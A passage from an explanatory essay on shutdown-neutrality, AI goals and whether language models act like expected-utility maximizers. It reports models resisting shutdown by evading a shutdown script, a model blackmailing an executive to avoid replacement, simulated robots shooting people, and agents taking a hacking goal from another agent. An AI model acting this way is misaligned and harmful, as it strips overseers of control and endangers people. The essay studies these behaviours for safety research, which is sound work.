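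Cullen and colleagues scored neutrality from 0 to 1 on boards with two possible lengths. An even split between the lengths scores 1, and an 80–20 split scores about 0.72. On the new boards, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. They also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents trained with an ordinary reward did. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the randomness kept the agents from memorizing the training boards.

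*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the work, also reports training two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Qwen chose the longer life 99.5% of the time before training and 48.7% afterwards, when it also almost never chose a worse option of the same length.

The more important test was whether the models would then refuse to accept lower scores in exchange for a better chance of a later shutdown, a choice the training had not covered. In 500 new prompts, a model could make a later shutdown more likely. As in the case of the chess robot, this raised its overall expected score but lowered its score for each possible shutdown time.

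| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Llama started below 50% and moved further from it, so training had not just made the models more random. Qwen passed a control test, because it still tended to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length. Llama became reluctant even in that case, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown at all. In an earlier version, with a smaller Llama model and prompts about influencing a human overseer, training reduced the rate from 91% to 47%.

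These results are encouraging for a brief training run, but the theory predicts that a neutral agent will never pay, and 30% is far above zero. The models were also only choosing among labelled options in a prompt, with no real ability to resist anything. The researchers plan to test agents in more realistic environments. They have not yet tested their central hypothesis, that neutrality is easier to instil reliably than good values. If it is no easier, neutrality will be of little use as a safeguard when training in good values fails.

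Thorstad thinks a neutral agent gives up too much. On the board with two coins, it collects 3 on average, while an ordinary maximizer collects 4. If the farther coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and the maximizer 100, and the gap grows without limit as that coin's value rises. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for it, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

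Thornley had anticipated a similar comparison, to a driver who refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect a parked car. The driver reasons badly because they would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so by its own preferences it makes no mistake. This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the user still gets fewer coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

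The coin example overstates the loss in deployment, where the agent would take the odds of each length as given instead of tossing a coin between lengths. The loss there would come from cases in which staying on is worth a sacrifice and nobody objects. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, for instance, a chess robot that has to give up one win to recharge faces the same trade-off as one that gives up a win to disable its switch, and it will let the battery run down. Designers would have to define shutdown to include the operators' switch but not the battery.

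### Forbidding the act

Designers could also rule out certain actions without changing the robot's preferences. A robot with the constraint "never disable your switch" chooses the best of its other actions, so it leaves the switch alone and expects 90 wins. The robot would not break this constraint for any number of extra wins, whereas it would accept a penalty if the gain were large enough.

Constraints of this kind are typical of deontology, the family of moral theories in which some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. The constraints apply to the agent's own acts. A robot that wanted to minimize the total number of disabled switches might disable its own to stop five other robots from disabling theirs, but a robot constrained not to disable its own switch would not.

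The hard part is defining what the constraint forbids. A ban on cutting the wire still lets the robot persuade someone else to cut it, but a ban on every act with any chance of making shutdown less likely leaves the robot almost no permitted actions. Designers therefore have to choose how high that chance must be before an act is forbidden, and a robot that wants more wins has a reason to look for acts just below that level.

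The philosopher William D'Alessandro argued in 2024 that an AI could follow a standard deontological theory correctly and still not be especially safe. Such theories are about what is right, and a machine's moral duties might sometimes conflict with keeping people safe. D'Alessandro thinks designers should put safety first in those cases. A ban on disabling the switch is easier to defend on safety grounds, because its purpose is to let people correct the robot's mistakes, including its moral ones.

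## 2022 to 2026: do language models behave like expected-utility maximizers?

Omohundro's chess robot has a goal because Omohundro gave it one. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its successors, get their behaviour from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of human writing. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like, and more recently to have a certain character and to solve mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. They use rewards only in the later stages, and they never write a utility function for the model to use.

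Whether a trained language model acts like an expected-utility maximizer is an empirical question, and the experimental results so far are mixed. Larger models state more consistent preferences, but models make erratic mistakes on long tasks.

### Maximizers and predictors

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, gives two definitions of an agent. In both, the agent cannot see the state of the world, z, directly. At each step t, it receives an observation x, which depends on the state, and takes an action, which affects the next state. Its world-model gives the probability of each observation in each state, and of each next state after each action. If the agent follows a policy π, its world-model assigns a probability Q(τ | π) to every trajectory τ, a complete record of states, observations and actions.

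The first kind of agent, the utility maximizer, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and assigns each trajectory a utility u(τ):

best policy = the π with the largest Σ_τ Q(τ | π) × u(τ)

This is the textbook's rule with the agent's own utility function in place of the performance measure. No computer can follow it exactly in a large world, because there are too many trajectories to add up.

The second kind, the active predictor, comes from theoretical neuroscience. It can hold only beliefs from some manageable family. After an observation x, it adopts the belief q with the smallest "variational free energy":

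F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ the exact Bayesian belief) − log(the probability it had given to x)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only if they are identical. The second term is the agent's surprise at x. The choice of q doesn't affect that surprise, so the agent ends up with the manageable belief closest to the exact one.

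The predictor's goal is also a probability distribution, g, over the observations it would like to receive. It chooses the policy with the lowest score, where:

score of π = Σₜ (expected value of −log g(xₜ)) − Σₜ (information xₜ is expected to give about zₜ)

In Levine's example, a creature whose distribution g assigns nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

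Without the information term, this agent would be an expected utility maximizer. Setting u(τ) = Σₜ log g(xₜ) converts between the two descriptions, at least for utilities that depend only on observations and add up over time. The information term rewards the agent for learning even when the knowledge doesn't improve its decisions, whereas an expected utility maximizer values information only for the better decisions it allows.

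The off-switch example shows that this can matter. Suppose each win is worth k, and so raises log g by k. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 90k and disabling it 99k, so the maximizer disables it for any positive k. But a robot that leaves the switch alone also finds out whether its operators had decided to switch it off. There is a 10% chance that they had, and to the predictor, resolving that uncertainty is worth 0.325 in natural logarithms. The predictor therefore leaves the switch alone if 9k is less than 0.325, which means that g makes 100 wins less than about 37 times as likely as none. Doubling every utility can therefore change a predictor's choice, though it never changes a maximizer's.

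After its first stage of training, a language model is a predictor in at least one sense. If r is the distribution of human writing and s is the model's, training lowers the model's average surprisal on human text, which equals KL(r ‖ s) plus a constant. The text is fixed in advance, so the model cannot make its predictions come true by changing it, and nothing in this stage supplies a g. Reinforcement learning adds an explicit objective. Citing Turner's essay on reward, Levine cautions that the trained model often does not adopt that objective.

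A model's behaviour is not enough to identify its goals, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. A robot that leaves its off switch alone may place little value on winning, or it may believe that the switch is broken. Some researchers have therefore asked models directly what they prefer.

### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best fitted this formula:

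P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root in the formula gives 84%.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with an election. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

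The researchers ran two further tests of whether the utilities guide the models' judgments and choices. In the first, the models ranked situations that led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more it valued situations according to where they were likely to lead, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. In the second, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

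This is the best evidence that language models have the kind of preferences von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires, but it is weak evidence of completeness. A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it has no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts a model's preferences as complete if its answers stay within the options offered. Someone made to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would pass that test even with no ranking of the two. A better test would make one option slightly better, like adding a dollar to the egg, and check whether the model's choices shift. Averaging over both orders of the options also makes a model that always picks the first one look perfectly indifferent.

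One result counts against the textbook picture. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent values a sum n months away at 1/(1 + n/2) of its face value. It prefers $1,300 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at about $173 and $143. A year later, it prefers the $1,000, which it can have at once, to the $1,300, which is still a month away and worth about $867 to it. It has reversed its preference without learning anything new, which an agent with a constant discount rate would never do.

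Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that rational agents would tend to protect their goals and seek power. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, but stress that this does not show models actively resisting such changes. Larger models also tended to disfavor outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, even though such power would be useful for many goals. Both findings concern models' stated preferences, and developers train models to give acceptable answers about power.

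### One ordering or several

The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted treats a model's inconsistent answers as noise around a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. With a single ordering and noise that affects every item independently and in the same way, a model that picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time must pick x over z at least 80% of the time.

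Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, compare every pair of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Earlier studies had found that models' answers change with the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels, so the researchers used four wordings, both orders and random labels. In nearly every case, the models' choices departed from a single consistent ranking by more than noise could explain. The departures remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

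For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Bales's example of a company board suggests one explanation for inconsistent answers. Each board member has consistent preferences, but their majority votes go in a circle. Chawla and colleagues proposed that a model draws each answer from one of several consistent orderings, and this often predicted new answers better than a single ordering did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents, and 1 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. On jokes, it was about 3 for Gemma. The orderings describe the answers, and the researchers do not claim that anything inside the model corresponds to them.

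The violations also appeared when models compared the populations of cities, so some of the inconsistency must come from how models make comparisons of any kind, rather than from divided values.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Suppose a model picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 60% of the time. Its majority choices form no cycle, but a single noisy ordering would require the last figure to be at least 90%. The study also doesn't show whether the inconsistency fades in the biggest systems, because the largest of its seven models has only about 35 billion parameters.

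Models also judge other people's preferences inconsistently. If a customer would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, the customer should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for judgments like these and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. This is mainly a problem for Russell's proposal, since a machine that estimated human preferences this way would be trying to satisfy inconsistent estimates. It is only weak evidence about the models' own preferences.

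### Systematic and scattered mistakes

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way every time, whereas one with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this contrast to study models' mistakes. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

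error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

Suppose two coding agents each fail one of four software tests on every run, so both have an error of 1/4. The first always fails the fourth test, so all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The second fails a randomly chosen test on each run. It passes each test three times in four, so its bias² is 1/16 and its variance is 3/16. Variance is therefore 75% of its error, which makes its incoherence 75%.

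Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, which might have explained the trend, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

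Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with those of smaller models, their errors were more systematic on easy questions but, if anything, more scattered on the hardest ones.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that the models improved more quickly at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

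That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² drops from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. More importantly, the tasks had right answers, and the researchers believed the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where the training objective is badly specified, they expect that flaw to account for most of the error as models improve. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt so that it can remove it again, for example, does so on every run, so its error has no variance.

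They also argue that almost no dynamical system acts as an optimizer of a fixed objective, so nobody should expect AI to become one without considerable effort. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions to predict power-seeking. Developers do not pick systems at random, and they put considerable effort into making models good at reaching objectives.

### Tests of shutdown and goal conflict

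Some experiments have given language models a choice similar to the chess robot's. In the most comprehensive of these, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, usually managed to keep answering. An instruction to comply with shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in most runs.

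Thorstad thinks unclear instructions may explain much of this. The models were told to finish a task, and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Researchers at Google DeepMind ended the resistance in three leading models by spelling out how to comply. They also ended it by telling the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model with a strong desire to survive would have had more reason to resist after being told that. Thorstad adds that the study covers only one task, in which no one could be seriously harmed.

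Omohundro's explanation could still hold if the instructions were unclear. A model that evades shutdown because it believes its job is to finish the problems reasons like the chess robot, with a goal that came from the prompt. A clearer prompt gives it a different goal. These experiments offer little evidence that models have a desire to survive that persists across tasks. They suggest that some models will remove an obstacle to whatever they take their task to be, so a person writing instructions has to foresee each obstacle that should stay in place.

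Role-play is the usual alternative explanation for how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 behaved in a test where it read a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to have the model shut down. In most runs, the model attempted to blackmail the executive. According to Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026), Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. On this account, the model acted as a predictor continuing a familiar kind of story.

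The two explanations make different predictions. If the model was continuing a story, blackmail should become rarer as the scene looks less like a thriller. If it was choosing a means to an end, blackmail should become rarer when the threat could not prevent the shutdown. A company whose model sent such a message to a real executive would have the same problem under either explanation.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested newer models with an obstacle instead of a shutdown. The models controlled a simulated delivery robot. In most runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot a protester blocking the warehouse entrance and then continued the delivery. Google's Gemini 4 Neon usually shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

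An agent that cared only about delivering the package might well have shot the protester, but it would have ignored the beating. Gemini seems to have acted to protect the worker. The differences between models also suggest that what developers train into them matters more here than any tendency common to all capable agents.

### The theorem in Minsky's example

Minsky imagined a program that took over Earth's resources to solve the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a statement, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers (Williams,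 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

The proof shows that a machine can be capable enough to help prove the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the planet. But Minsky was imagining a program with a single goal, whereas Claude worked with a mathematician, Alpöge. In Alpöge's account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore very weak evidence about what an unsupervised maximizer would have done.

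An earlier failure is slightly more informative. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found another result. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, whereas the program in Minsky's thought experiment would have tried to acquire more computers. Still, this is a single episode, described by Claude's developer, and Claude may have had no way to obtain more computers.

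### Longer tasks and more reinforcement learning

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the warning sign people had most often named in advance. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he predicted that the same methods would make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. His forecast concerns ability, but there are reasons to think the training that produces such ability also makes models more like the textbook rational agent.

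AI systems are taking on longer tasks, which they can't finish reliably without correcting their own mistakes. Levine reports that the software tasks they can complete about half the time have grown from ones that take a skilled person seconds to ones that take about sixteen hours, as of May 2026. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. Noticing mistakes and getting back on course is much of what it means to be goal-directed. Hägele and colleagues note that variance builds up only if nothing corrects it, and the models they tested date from 2025, so the variance they measured may shrink as correction improves.

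Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel showing that an agent able to handle a large enough range of goals with many steps must have an accurate model of its world, in the sense that one can calculate from its policy how the environment responds to actions. The error in this calculation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n parts.

Omohundro's argument depends on a lasting goal as well as foresight, and the theorem does not provide one. Reinforcement learning might, since it rewards results. But if the reward is 1 for a proof that passes the checker and 0 otherwise, a model that stops at the first valid proof gets the same reward as one that would have seized a data centre to improve its chances. Developers usually give models a new task in each conversation, and they train them to follow instructions and avoid harm while also training them to succeed.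 A model trained this way could become extremely good at long tasks while still taking its goals from its instructions.

That would be reassuring only if people controlled the instructions, and they may not. Levine notes that when AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of them had adopted that goal from another AI agent. A model that takes up a new goal with every task, and removes whatever obstructs it, also has the same reasons as the chess robot to avoid being switched off until the task ends.
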